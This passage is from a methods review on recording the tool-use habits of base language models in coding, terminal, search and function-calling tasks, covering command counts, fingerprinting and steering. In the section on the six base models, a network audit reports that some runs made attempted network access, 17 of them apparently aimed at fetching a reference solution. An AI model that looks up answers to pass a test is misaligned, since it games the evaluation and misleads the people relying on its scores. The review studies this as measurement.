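where T is the temperature. Suppose one token decides between `grep` and Python, and the model puts 90% on `grep` and 10% on Python. At T = 0.7 these become 95.8% and 4.2%. ASAP also uses a top-p setting of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. Here `grep` reaches it alone. If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, Python will never appear at this point, however many runs the experimenter makes. In a choice between two tokens, any preference above about 89% turns into a fixed rule in this way. These settings are sensible for solving tasks, but a count of habits should use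 a temperature of 1 and no top-p cutoff, at least as a check.

Length limits can have a similar effect, because they cut off long actions before short ones. ASAP allows 2,048 tokens for the reasoning and the action together. Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA initially allowed 512 tokens in their method for running base models in a harness, and 95% of generations hit the limit and broke off in the middle of a command. Doubling the limit raised the share of usable outputs from 68% to 80%. Any model that tends to write long scripts would have looked worse than it was under the lower limit.

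### Starting from the task statement alone

Removing the prefix would avoid most of these problems, but most of the base models NVIDIA tested solved nothing without it. Given the task statement alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three Nemotron models (Ultra, Super and Nano) all failed every task, and only the Qwen model solved any. The post-trained versions of all six models score between 38.8% and 80.6%, with Qwen's in fourth place. The test would therefore have been a misleading way to choose a base model for further training.

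The five models that scored zero can often write a correct edit once the investigation is done. Yu and colleagues also started them from the recorded run of a stronger agent, just before the step that fixed the problem, and let each model make eight attempts per opening. On 98 such openings from SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron Nano succeeded at least once on 18% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 68%, with the other three in between. These openings contain the whole investigation, which is far more help than three steps.

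Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only model that both teams ran without a prefix, and their results roughly agree. Qin and colleagues measured 24.00% on their 100 tasks, and Yu and colleagues measured 20.2%. With so few tasks, the 24.00% has a standard error of around three points, so sampling error could account for the gap. The teams also presented the tasks differently and used slightly different temperatures. The agreement helps explain why Qwen's 34.23% on the full benchmark with ASAP is 14 points above Yu and colleagues' result, since the three prefix steps alone raised the score by nine points in the 100-task test.

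The five zeros are harder to explain because they could reflect either the models or the way the harness presented the task. MiMo solved 28.00% without a prefix in ASAP's format, so Qwen is not the only base model that can start from the task alone. But nobody has published results for the DeepSeek or Nemotron models in that format, and Yu and colleagues did not run MiMo.

Yu and colleagues think base models fail because they cannot reliably produce well-formed tool calls. To connect base models to the harness for the runs with recorded openings, they turned the conversation into plain text with role labels and ended it with a label announcing a tool call. On one checkpoint, 47.9% of the outputs continued in prose, and over half of those included an invented tool result or user message. They got better results by writing the opening characters of the action for the model, so that its first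 token already fell inside a command. In a trial on eight openings, this raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50% and the share that edited the repository from 10% to 27%. But asking for a short plan before the action cut usable actions from 56% to 38%. ASAP has the model reason before every action and still gets workable runs, so the drop may depend on the format around the reasoning.

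These runs also included a much stronger hint than ASAP's. Before each action, the prompt included a line stating that the investigation was complete and requesting exactly one edit to the existing source. Without this line, base models tended to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduced the bug. A habit probe should record such tendencies, but the instruction suppresses them, so the edit rate from these runs doesn't show how readily a base model edits.

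It is unclear whether the runs from the task statement alone used the same connection. If they did, rigid JSON probably didn't cause the zeros, because on SWE-bench Verified that connection required commands in a fenced text block. Whenever a model scores zero, a technical fault also needs to be ruled out. Yu and colleagues saw one model score zero when their servers were overloaded and 34.7% on a clean rerun, because failed requests looked the same as failed attempts. They have since capped the load and discard empty results from overloaded periods.

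Nor has anyone confirmed that Qwen does so well because it was trained on agent-formatted text. The model card describes the checkpoint as pre-trained only and intended for fine-tuning and in-context learning experiments, not for direct interaction. It adds that training covered the control tokens of the official chat template, so that people can fine-tune the model efficiently. The training data therefore probably included some chat-formatted text, but the card doesn't specify whether any of it showed agents at work.

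Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base in ASAP's format, once with no prefix and once with a three-step prefix, would answer part of the question. If it solved tasks without a prefix, the way the NVIDIA runs presented the tasks probably caused its score of zero there. If it solved them only with the three steps, it would seem to need a demonstration of how to begin, and a study of its opening moves would have to elicit them some other way. Whoever does either run should publish the full opening text, because without a prefix that text is the model's only guide to what each tag does.

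## Recording commands and workflows in terminal and repository tasks

Tool-use habits have to be identified from the transcripts that runs in a working scaffold produce. With ASAP, Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They published success rates, rates of some behaviours such as testing, and an analysis of failures, but no counts of individual commands. The available command counts come from studies of post-trained agents, which also show how easily such counts can be wrong.

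### What the six base models did

Across the SWE-agent and OpenHands scaffolds, pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 4.00% to 39.23%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in the Terminus-2 scaffold, it ranged from 12.50% to 26.69%. The table adds the number of tasks that each model solved in all eight runs. (The Terminal-Bench percentages correspond to a set of 89 tasks.)

| Base model | SWE-agent: solved in all eight runs, of 500 | OpenHands: solved in all eight runs, of 500 | Terminal-Bench pass@1, % | Terminal-Bench pass@8, % | Terminal-Bench: solved in all eight runs, of 89 |
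|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 82 | 70 | 25.84 | 41.57 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67 | 69 | 26.69 | 44.94 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 51 | 19.80 | 30.34 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4 | 11 | 16.01 | 33.71 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 0 | 13.76 | 20.22 | 5 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0 | 0 | 12.50 | 20.22 | 4 |

Tasks that a model solves in all eight runs are useful for studying its habits because they give eight complete workflows to compare. The two weakest models have no such tasks on SWE-bench, and an experimenter who kept only their successful runs would be judging their habits from a small and probably easy set of tasks. A model's method can also vary across eight successful runs. For example, it could find the faulty line with `grep` in four runs and by opening files in the other four.

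In the 100-task comparison, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B edited more readily than MiMo-V2.5, but a smaller share of its patches passed (43.6% against 63.3%). Of Qwen's 128 failed patches, 19 changed no product code and 44 broke something that had worked before. Of MiMo's 73 failed patches, 5 changed no product code and 20 broke something. MiMo's median failed patch was also smaller, with 11 changed lines against Qwen's 16. When Qin and colleagues read Qwen's patches, they often found changes to the wrong layer of the code, partial fixes, or changes broader than the task needed.

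MiMo's better record may partly reflect which tasks it tried to fix. If it edits mainly when the fault is easy to find, more of its patches will pass even if it edits no more carefully than Qwen. Comparing only tasks where both models produced a patch would remove some of this effect. The gap is also smaller on the full 500-task benchmark, where dividing each model's success rate by its share of non-empty patches gives about 44% for Qwen and 58% for MiMo.

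On the full benchmark, Qwen ran tests in 85.9% of its runs and MiMo in 76.8%, but they explicitly submitted a result in only 20.6% and 26.8%, far less often than their post-trained versions. These submission rates are lower than the success rates, so at least 13% of Qwen's runs and 10% of MiMo's must have fixed the problem without submitting. Most of those runs probably reached the 30-step limit. If a model fixes a bug and then keeps checking until it runs out of steps, its patch doesn't reveal that habit.

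The network audit comes closest to a count of one kind of command. It found attempted network access in 144 trajectories (0.6% of the total). Qwen3-30B-A3B produced 86 of these, or 2.15% of its own runs, Gemma4-26B-A4B produced 25, and the other four models produced between 7 and 9 each. Qin and colleagues flagged 17 that seemed aimed at a reference solution and 41 as attempts to read documentation, so at least 86 of the 144 had some other purpose.

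The two models that tried the network most are also the two weakest at fixing the bugs. Models may try the network when they are stuck, in which case a stronger model with the same inclination would rarely do so, but six models are too few to tell. Even if every apparent search for a solution had succeeded, no model's pass@1 would have risen by more than 0.23 points.

### Turning a transcript into counts

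Searching for network access requires recognising only one kind of command, but a full count has to assign every command to a category, and the program's name often isn't enough to determine which.

Recording starts with removing everything the model didn't write, including the borrowed steps and any hints. The rest must be split into single commands, because a model can join several with `&&`, a semicolon, a pipe or a line break. A shell parser does this more reliably than a search for those characters, which can also appear inside quotation marks. A heredoc, which passes the lines below a command to it as input, is part of that command, however many lines it has.

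Each command then gets a label for what it did. `cat` normally prints a file, but with a redirect it writes one. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) counted 88,208 uses of `cat` by the post-trained model DeepSeek-V3.2, and 50.9% of them were writes. Treating every use as a read would have inflated the number of observation commands by 32%. Similarly, `sed -n` prints lines and `sed -i` changes them. In the sample transcript that Qin and colleagues give for ASAP, `find . -name "*.py" | grep models` uses `grep` to filter file names, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a preference for searching file contents with `grep`.

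Python commands are the hardest to classify because a script can search, edit, test or do all three. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify such commands by their arguments, redirection and script content as well as their names. Their parser still can't fully recover shell commands that a script constructs while it runs.

As an example, suppose a base model continues the timeout task after three borrowed steps and writes the following six turns:

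```
4  grep -rn timeout app | head -5
5  cat app/config.py
6  sed -i '12s/30/60s/' app/config.py
7  python3 -m pytest -q tests
8  cat > app/config.py <<'EOF'
   (the whole file again, with the value 60)
   EOF
9  python3 -m pytest -q tests && git diff
```

The edit in turn 6 writes `60s`, which is not valid Python, so the tests fail in turn 7. They pass in turn 9, and the model submits. The six turns contain eight commands:

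| Turn | Command | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `grep -rn timeout app` | search | finds line 12 |
| 4 | `head -5` | filter for the search | |
| 5 | `cat app/config.py` | read | |
| 6 | `sed -i` on `config.py` | edit in place | introduces an error |
| 7 | `python3 -m pytest` | test | fails |
| 8 | `cat >` with a heredoc | edit by rewriting the file | corrects the error |
| 9 | `python3 -m pytest` | test | passes |
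| 9 | `git diff` | read | |

A script that labelled every `cat` as a read would miss the second edit, so the model would appear to have made a failing test pass without changing anything.

The order of the commands gives the workflow. With the filter treated as part of the search, the roles run: search, read, edit, test, edit, test, read, submit. A transition rate describes how often one role leads to another:

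rate from a to b = (times b comes directly after a) ÷ (times anything comes directly after a)

Here a test follows each of the two edits, so the edit-to-test rate is 100%. An edit follows one of the two tests, so the test-to-edit rate is 50%. These figures mean little for a single run, but over several hundred runs they would show whether the model usually tests its changes.

Four other facts belong in the record of each run:

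- First action: a search with `grep`, following three borrowed steps.
- Testing: the model ran a relevant test after its last edit.
- Re-editing: it changed the code after one failed test out of one. Runs without a failed test give no information about this and stay out of the calculation.
- Stopping: it submitted after a passing test. Other endings include submitting untested work, repeating an action until the scaffold stops the run, and reaching the step limit.

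Separating the first edit from later ones is also useful. The model in this example used `sed` and then a heredoc, but the failure may have caused the switch, so the two edits can't be treated as independent choices.

Yang and colleagues add a measure of whether an agent looks at the relevant files before acting. Their targeted observation ratio is

TOR = (actions with an earlier observation of a related path) ÷ (all actions)

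In the example, reading `config.py` supports both edits. The model never looked in `tests`, so nothing it did supports the two test runs. Counting edits and test runs as actions gives a ratio of 2/4, or 50%. But the borrowed steps listed the `tests` directory, and counting that observation would raise the ratio to 100%. A probe with a prefix should report the ratio both with and without the observations in the borrowed steps.

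The ratio can reveal differences in style between models that all succeed. On about 8,100 tasks that four post-trained models all solved in the same scaffold, the ratio was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Different success rates can't explain this gap, so it is better evidence of a habit than the contrast between Qwen and MiMo. But the ratio also depends on the prompt, and Claude's rose to 6.6% when Yang and colleagues instructed it to inspect the environment and relevant files before changing anything.

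### Command counts from post-trained agents

Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both counted commands by DeepSeek models in Terminus-2, whose only tool is a terminal. The DeepSeek-V3.2 runs are attempts at tasks built from Stack Overflow questions, and the DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs are attempts at tasks built from published "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents. Adding up the separate lists of observations and actions for DeepSeek-V3.2 makes the two counts easier to compare:

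| Measure | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15,389, including failures | 1,270, all successful |
| Commands | 291,984 | 39,136 |
| Share of `cat` | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| Share of `cat`, `python3` and `ls` together | 56.0% | 69.5% |
| Share of commands that observe | 47.4% | 84.7% |
| First turns that only observe | 40.0% | 95.6% |
| Action-only turns followed by an observation-only turn | at most 17% | 53.1% |

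The same three programs lead both counts, so a base model that relied heavily on them would not be unusual. The two models appear to observe at very different rates, but the papers also classify commands differently. Yang and colleagues count running Python as an action, whereas Shi and colleagues look at what the script does. Relabelling all of DeepSeek-V3.2's Python commands as observations would raise its observation share only from 47% to 59%, so the treatment of Python alone can't explain the gap. The tasks, the models, the exclusion of failed runs and other labelling rules could all contribute. A comparison between a base model and these agents should run one classifier over all the transcripts instead of using the published percentages.

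A first turn that contains an observation does not always begin with one. In 95.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's runs, the first turn contained an observation, and Yang and colleagues conclude that agents almost always investigate before acting. But more than half of the first turns mixed observations with actions, and across all runs, 48% of mixed turns had an observation only after the action. Recording the order of individual commands shows which came first. It also makes comparison with ASAP easier, since ASAP ends a turn after one action block, while Terminus-2 accepts a list of commands.

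To write files, DeepSeek-V3.2 used `cat` with a redirect or heredoc in 29.2% of its actions and `sed` in 2.2%, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for writing complete files over editing in place. However, many terminal tasks require new output files, which are impractical to create with `sed`, so the ratio reflects both the model's preference and the tasks' requirements. Counting only changes to existing files, where both methods work, would separate the two. SWE-bench suits this better than tasks built from Stack Overflow questions because fixing a bug usually means changing existing code.

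The restriction to successful runs limits the DeepSeek-V4-Pro figures in another way. Shi and colleagues point out that without failed runs for comparison, their counts can't show which behaviours help an agent succeed. (They also call the Qwen3.5 models that they fine-tuned "base models", but those models appear to have been post-trained already, and the command counts don't cover them.)

### Identifying a model from its behaviour

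If models have stable habits, a classifier should be able to tell them apart by their actions. Oderinwale (2026) tested this in *Agent trajectories as programs*, using public runs of coding agents on SWE-bench. She reduced each run to actions such as searching the repository, reading a file, editing and running a test, and compared how often each action followed another. A classifier matched an unseen run to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on tasks absent from the training data, so the classifier wasn't simply recognising tasks.

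Some of this accuracy comes from the scaffolds. Agentless, for example, takes a model through a fixed sequence of locating, patching and validating, and its runs are almost perfectly identifiable. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which both ran in SWE-agent, were hard to tell apart. Claude 3.5, which ran in both scaffolds, searched or read at least twice before its first edit in 36% of SWE-agent runs and 100% of Agentless runs, a difference that has little to do with the model.

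The counts also depend on how the software labels actions. According to Oderinwale's figures, Claude 4 never ran a test within five steps of an edit, although it solved 59% of its tasks. That could be a real habit, or the software may have labeled its test commands as something else. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% is therefore a good reason to read some transcripts.

A behaviour that identifies a model can still be rare. The most distinctive transition for DeepSeek-R1 in the DARS scaffold, from searching the repository to creating a file, was 31.6 times as common as the baseline but made up only 2.2% of the agent's transitions. For Claude 4, the most distinctive transition was from reading one file to reading another. It was only 5 times as common as the baseline but made up 60.3% of transitions, so it describes much better what the model usually did.

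To compare whole sets of actions, Oderinwale uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy of a distribution in bits, a measure of how spread out it is. If one model searches with `grep` 94% of the time and with Python 6%, and another splits 55% to 45%, their divergence is about 0.16.

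In her data, the divergence was 0.250 between a model and the teacher whose trajectories it had learned from, 0.518 between generations of the same model family, and 0.533 for the same model in two scaffolds. Changing the scaffold altered behaviour about as much as moving to another generation of model. A difference in counts between two base models can therefore be attributed to the models only if both ran in the same scaffold.

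Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, use small repository tasks designed to bring out differences in behaviour. Each of three tasks has two versions:

| Behaviour | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fix | The prompt leaves testing to the agent | The prompt asks the agent to run the tests |
| Recovering from a failure | The first test run works normally | The first test run fails with an error marked as safe to retry |
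| Resolving a conflict | The tests agree with the instructions | One test contradicts the instructions |

One run of each version produces a fingerprint of 272 features, such as whether the agent checked its final edit and whether it looked for the cause of a failure before trying again. For 24 models, the closest match was correct between 91.39% and 98.89% of the time, depending on the scaffold, compared with about 4% for guessing. This required separate reference runs for each scaffold. When models outside the reference set were included, balanced accuracy, which weights known and unknown models equally, was about 80%. Of the 272 features, 58 describe the agent's messages about its plans and results rather than its tool use.

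The paired tasks could also be useful for base models. An experimenter could make the first test run fail and count how often the model retries, reads the error or edits the code. Wang and colleagues keep the results for both versions, not just the difference between them, because a model that always tests and one that never does would both have a difference of zero. They also distinguish planned failures from those the agent encountered, since if the model never runs the tests, the run can't show how it responds when they fail.

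Neither fingerprinting study compares a model with its own base checkpoint, so the results don't show when the identifying habits arose. A classifier for base models could tell a strong model from a weak one by counting malformed commands, so a test for habits should use only choices in which the models could carry out more than one option.

### The missing table for base models

No one seems to have published a command-frequency table for a base model. The published results don't show whether MiMo searches with `grep` more often than Qwen does, or whether either rewrites whole files as often as DeepSeek-V3.2. Finding out may not require new runs, because Qin and colleagues have already scanned the actions in their 24,000 trajectories for network access, and a similar scan could count the programs used.

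A simple list of programs would have the same weakness as the comparison of heredocs with `sed`. A more useful table would group commands by the situation in which the model used them:

| Situation | Alternatives to count | Cases to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding text in the repository | `grep`, a Python search, opening files one by one | An earlier step already showed the location |
| Changing an existing file | `sed`, a Python script, rewriting the file with a heredoc | The task requires a new file |
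| Checking a change | Existing tests, a new test script, reading the diff, no check | No test can run in the container |
| Responding to a failed test | Reading the error or code, editing the code, editing the test, rerunning unchanged | The model didn't run a test, or none failed |
| Finishing | Submitting after a check, submitting without one, looping, reaching the step limit | The run ended because of a server fault |

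For each checkpoint and situation, the table should give the number of runs in which at least two alternatives were workable, the number of different tasks those runs came from, and the share of those runs that used each alternative first. It should have separate columns for runs with borrowed steps, runs without them, and actions the scaffold couldn't parse. The number of tasks matters because repeated runs on one task are less informative than runs on different tasks.

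Counting the first choice in each run also stops a few long runs from dominating the totals. Suppose a model searches with `grep` 30 times in one run and with a single Python script in each of nine others. `grep` then accounts for 77% of its search commands, but the model starts with Python in 90% of its runs.

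## Recording choices in search and function-calling tasks

In a terminal, a model does almost everything through one tool, so the choices worth recording are between commands. Search and function-calling tasks usually offer several tools, and a model makes up to four separate choices: whether to call a tool, which tool to call, what arguments to give it, and when to stop and answer.

The rate at which a model uses search combines how often it calls a tool with how often it picks search when it does, so models with different habits can have the same rate. Suppose one model calls a tool on 40% of requests and picks the search engine in 90% of those calls, while another calls a tool on 90% of requests and picks the search engine in 40% of its calls. Both use search on 36% of requests, even though the second calls tools more than twice as often.

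### A test item for each choice

Function-calling benchmarks usually accept only one response to each request, so they measure mistakes. A preference shows only where at least two responses would work:

| Choice | Item | Workable responses | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | "What is the capital of Australia?", with a search tool listed | Answering from memory, or searching | The model answers correctly with no tool listed, and can write a valid search call |
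| Which tool | "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?", with a web search and an encyclopedia lookup | Either tool | Both tools return the answer, and the model can call each one when it is the only tool listed |
| What arguments | The same question, with only the web search | A few keywords, the whole question, or a query that already names the suspected architect | All three kinds of query return a page with the answer |
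| When to stop | The same question, after one search has returned a page naming the architect | Answering, or opening a second source | The model can copy the name from the page when the text calls for an answer |

The experimenter should change the order of the listed tools from run to run, because a model may be more likely to choose whichever comes first. Later choices also depend on earlier ones. If a model never calls a tool, its runs don't show which tool it would choose. The experimenter can then write the opening characters of a call for the model to complete, but those runs don't measure whether the model would have called a tool on its own.

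### Whether to call: a base model and its tuned version

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared a base model with its post-trained version on over-calling, or calling a tool when the request doesn't warrant it. They used When2Call, a benchmark that pairs each request with a list of tools. A separate language model classified each response as a tool call, a question asking the user for missing information, a direct answer, or a statement that the model can't help.

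The first test covered six small post-trained models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. The models called a tool on 92% to 99% of the requests that needed one, but responded correctly to only 2% to 42% of those that didn't. In one example, the user asks for music on Spotify without giving the song or the device, and the model calls the tool anyway.

A false call of this kind is an error and not strictly a habit, since the call can't work without the missing details. The model may not have noticed that they were missing. But the errors are so heavily skewed toward calling that they suggest a general readiness to call. A fairer test of preference would leave out a detail that has a sensible default. For example, if the user asks for a particular album and the tool plays in the living room by default, the model could reasonably call at once or ask which room.

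#### What the offset m* measures

Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether models over-call because the internal signals for calling are too strong, or because the decision leans towards calling even when the signals balance. They measured this as follows:

1. They recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, at the last token of the prompt. At this point the model has read the request but written nothing. In Qwen3.5-4B the list has 2,560 numbers.
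2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Here it uses at most 80 of 20,480 features at a time, which makes it easier to find the ones that track a particular behaviour.
3. They picked out features that are more active before the model calls a tool and others that are more active before it asks for information. The main analysis uses up to 25 of each.
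4. For each request they subtracted the average activation of the no-call features from that of the call features. The result is the margin, m.
5. They fitted a curve that gives the probability of a call at each margin.

The curve is

P(call | m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βm + β₀))

where β is the effect of the margin and β₀ is a constant. The probability is one half at

m* = −β₀ ÷ β

If the decision depended only on which group of features was more active, m* would be zero. A negative m* means that the model is equally likely to ask or call when the no-call features outweigh the call features by that amount. For the tuned Qwen3.5-4B, β is about 4.0 and m* is −0.533, so the model calls 89% of the time when the two groups are equally active. At a margin of −1, the probability of a call falls to about 13%.

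#### The comparison

Shi and colleagues then ran Qwen3.5-4B-Base on the same prompts, with the same judge and tool format, and trained a separate autoencoder on it. The fit uses only responses the judge classified as tool calls or requests for information.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Qwen3.5-4B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the fit | 2,345 | 2,308 |
| Tool calls among them | 1,947 (83.0%) | 1,889 (81.8%) |
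| Probability of a call at m = 0 | 96.2% | 89.4% |
| Offset m* (95% interval) | −0.691 (−0.728 to −0.651) | −0.533 (−0.588 to −0.487) |

The base model's interval lies entirely below zero, so the model already leaned towards calling tools before post-training. Across all 3,652 prompts, tool calls made up 65.85% of the base model's responses and 59.23% of the tuned model's. Shi and colleagues conclude that post-training reduced the tendency but did not create it.

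The call counts above include correct calls, so they don't measure over-calling by themselves. Combining them with the other published rates and totals gives a fuller breakdown:

| Correct response | Prompts | Calls by the base model | Calls by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | 1,295 | 1,265 (97.7%) | 1,248 (96.4%) |
| Ask for missing information | 1,062 | 682 (64.2%) | 641 (60.4%) |
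| Neither | 1,295 | 458 (35.4%) | 274 (21.2%) |

By elimination, the last row covers requests where the model should have answered directly or said it couldn't help. About three quarters of the drop in calls comes from this row, which the offset analysis leaves out. When information was missing, the tuned model made 41 fewer false calls but asked the right kind of question only 13 more times, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.383).

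Only the signs of the two offsets can be compared between models, not their sizes, because each autoencoder has its own scale. When Shi and colleagues retrained the tuned model's autoencoder with a different random seed, its m* moved from −0.533 to −0.703, slightly beyond the base model's value.

Even the sign of β₀ depends partly on the call counts, because β₀ rises with the share of responses that are calls. If the margins before calls and before questions were mirror images around zero, the imbalance in the tuned model's responses would by itself give a β₀ of about 1.5, compared with the fitted value of about 2.1. Much of the offset may therefore reflect how often the model calls. An intervention on the tuned models gives stronger evidence of an internal lean toward calling. Shifting Qwen3.5-4B's hidden state to cancel the offset raised its accuracy on no-call requests from 37.8% to 51.1%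 and lowered it on call requests from 96.0% to 91.8%. The same method did not help Gemma 3 4B, and Shi and colleagues did not try it on the base model.

#### Why the training stage remains unknown

Qwen3.5-4B-Base reflects all of its training before post-training, so its tendency to call tools could have come from general pretraining, instruction data or agent trajectories. It is unclear how much agent-formatted text the model saw. The base model asked for missing information on 35% of the requests that required it, almost as often as the tuned model. Assistants typically ask for missing information, so the base model may already have learned from assistant-style data.

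The prompt may also contribute. It lists the tools and explains how to write a call, which makes a call a natural continuation for any model that follows the format. Shi and colleagues showed that the tuned models are sensitive to wording by adding one sentence to the prompt: "When the user's request lacks necessary details, ask before taking action." Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose by 40 points on no-call requests and fell by 28 points on call requests. Both changes are much larger than any difference between the base and tuned models on those requests. Reports of a call rate should therefore always include the full prompt, and ideally the rates under two or three other wordings.

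### Which tool: reading the choice before the model writes it

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, also worked with the hidden state at the last prompt token, but they studied the choice between tools. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from a few requests that need it, which gave one "tool vector" per tool. To read a new request, they compared its hidden state h with each tool vector v by cosine similarity,

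cos(h, v) = (h · v) ÷ (|h| × |v|)

and took the closest. On BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, they compared this readout with the tool name each model actually wrote:

| Model | Base: right tool written, % | Base: right tool read, % | Tuned: right tool written, % | Tuned: right tool read, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | 69 | not given | not given |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 75 | 92 | 74 |
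| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 61 | 95 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 82 | 90 | 53 |

The readout from base models may reflect what the request is about, rather than a correct tool choice that the model has made but fails to output. A small text encoder given only the request, with no list of tools, identified the right tool 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues also scored the readout against the benchmark's answer, not the model's own choice. To work as a habit probe, the readout would have to predict which of two suitable tools the model goes on to call.

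The low scores for written calls depend partly on the task. Supplying the first characters of the JSON answer didn't help the 1B and 4B Gemma base models, which stayed below 4%, but Qwen 3 4B Base wrote the right function name 58% of the time without this help and 80% with it. In a separate test with 15 simple tools and the call already opened, Gemma 3 4B's base version named the right tool for 10 of 15 requests, and Llama's for 13. A model that scores poorly on BFCL may still do well enough to be used in a probe with simpler items.

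#### Steering the choice

To test whether the tool vectors affect behaviour, Wu and colleagues subtracted the vector for tool a from the vector for tool b and added 0.7 times the difference to the hidden state of a request for a. They did this once, at the last prompt token of the final layer, and let the model write the rest normally. The test counted as a success if the model wrote the full name of b. With 15 tools there are 210 ordered pairs:

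| Model | Base: switched to b | Tuned: switched to b |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57 (27%) | 118 (56%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 130 (62%) | 163 (78%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 (43%) | 126 (60%) |

Without steering, these base models named b in at most 5 of the 210 pairs, so the vectors clearly influence them. However, a change at the final layer could work just by raising the score of the target tool's name. Wu and colleagues showed that this does not fully explain the effect in three tuned models, because their steering direction switched more calls in the middle layers than a direction built only to raise the name's score. They did not make this comparison for base models.

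Another test suggests that tuning preserves much of the model's internal arrangement. In Gemma 3 4B, tool vectors from the base model worked on the tuned version, and vice versa, with 78% to 93% of their usual accuracy at middle layers. So there is good evidence that base models carry information about the relevant tool before they call tools reliably, but not that this information amounts to a choice.

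Some of the requests that Wu and colleagues used for steering fit several tools. "Keep track of Apple for me", for example, could lead to a stock lookup, a note or a news search. An experimenter could measure a base model's preferences by giving it these requests without steering and counting its first choices.

Tool names can also confound a preference test. Four of the 15 tools had names starting with `get`, and steering never switched any of the eight larger tuned models from one of these tools to another, because steering affects only the first token. In a preference test, a model's inclination to write a common word like `get` could be mistaken for a preference for the weather tool. Giving every tool a different first word, and swapping the names between tools in half the runs, would distinguish the two.

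### What arguments

A model can name a suitable tool and still fail to write a usable call. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can post-train small base models, and published the untrained models' scores for comparison. On a part of BFCL that requires correct syntax and exact argument values, the four base models averaged 1.5% without examples and 1.7% with them. The official instruction-tuned versions averaged 85.0%. Examples helped much more on grade-school mathematics, where they raised the base models' average from 20.4% to 45.0%.

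One of the four is Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote the right tool name 58% to 80% of the time in Wu and colleagues' tests. The four models averaged 1.7%, so none can have scored above 6.8%. The gap has several possible causes, since the prompts and test items differ and Wu and colleagues accepted any output that contained the right name. But it suggests that a model's score for exact calls can be close to zero even when its choice of tool is measurable. Tool name, argument names and argument values therefore need separate records.

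Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. In one run, an AI agent with ten hours on a single GPU trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on this test, compared with 67% for the official version. That fits their explanation, although the agent trained the model only for this test.

Arguments depend heavily on the tool, so comparisons between models should use calls to the same one. When Wu and colleagues steered the tuned Gemma 3 4B from the stock tool to the search tool, the argument changed from the ticker `AAPL` to the query "Apple stock price". Writing the new tool's name into the prompt had much the same effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced familiar parameter names with labels such as `p1`, the share of Gemma's calls that fitted the tool's description fell from 70% to 10%. Experimenters should therefore keep ordinary parameter names if they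 want to see argument habits rather than confusion.

The steering examples also hint at what such a habit could look like. When Wu and colleagues steered the request "Set alarm for 7am" towards the stock tool, tuned Gemma and Qwen both filled in Apple's ticker, though nothing in the request called for Apple, while tuned Llama made up `ALRM`. For a base model, the experimenter could start a call to a tool with one free argument, such as a city for a sample weather report, and count the values the model fills in over several hundred samples.

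### When to stop, and which sources to open

Search tasks involve all four choices repeatedly. Qin and colleagues ran their six base models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. Each model made eight attempts per question. (The percentages correspond to 830 questions.)

| Base model | Pass@1, % | Pass@8, % | Solved in all eight runs, of 830 |
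|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 29.44 | 46.51 | 125 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.31 | 43.01 | 97 |
| GLM-4.5 | 23.34 | 37.47 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.53 | 34.94 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.36 | 32.89 | 29 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 14.64 | 30.72 | 20 |

The order is the same as for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, except that GLM-4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B swap places. These success rates don't show which queries the models wrote, which sources they preferred, or how often they could have answered from memory. Running the same questions without the search tool would help measure the last of these.

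The runs would still be useful for studying habits, since even the weakest model solved 20 questions in all eight attempts. An experimenter could check whether a model words its queries the same way each time. Some runs should leave out the borrowed opening steps, which may already contain another model's queries.

To test whether a model prefers one source over another, the experimenter can return two results that both contain the answer, such as an encyclopedia article and an official website, and swap their order in half the runs. Suppose the model opens the encyclopedia first in 90% of runs when it is listed first and in 60% when it is listed second. The average is 75%, compared with the 50% expected if only position mattered, so the model favours the encyclopedia. It also favours the top result, since it opens the encyclopedia first more often when the encyclopedia is at the top.

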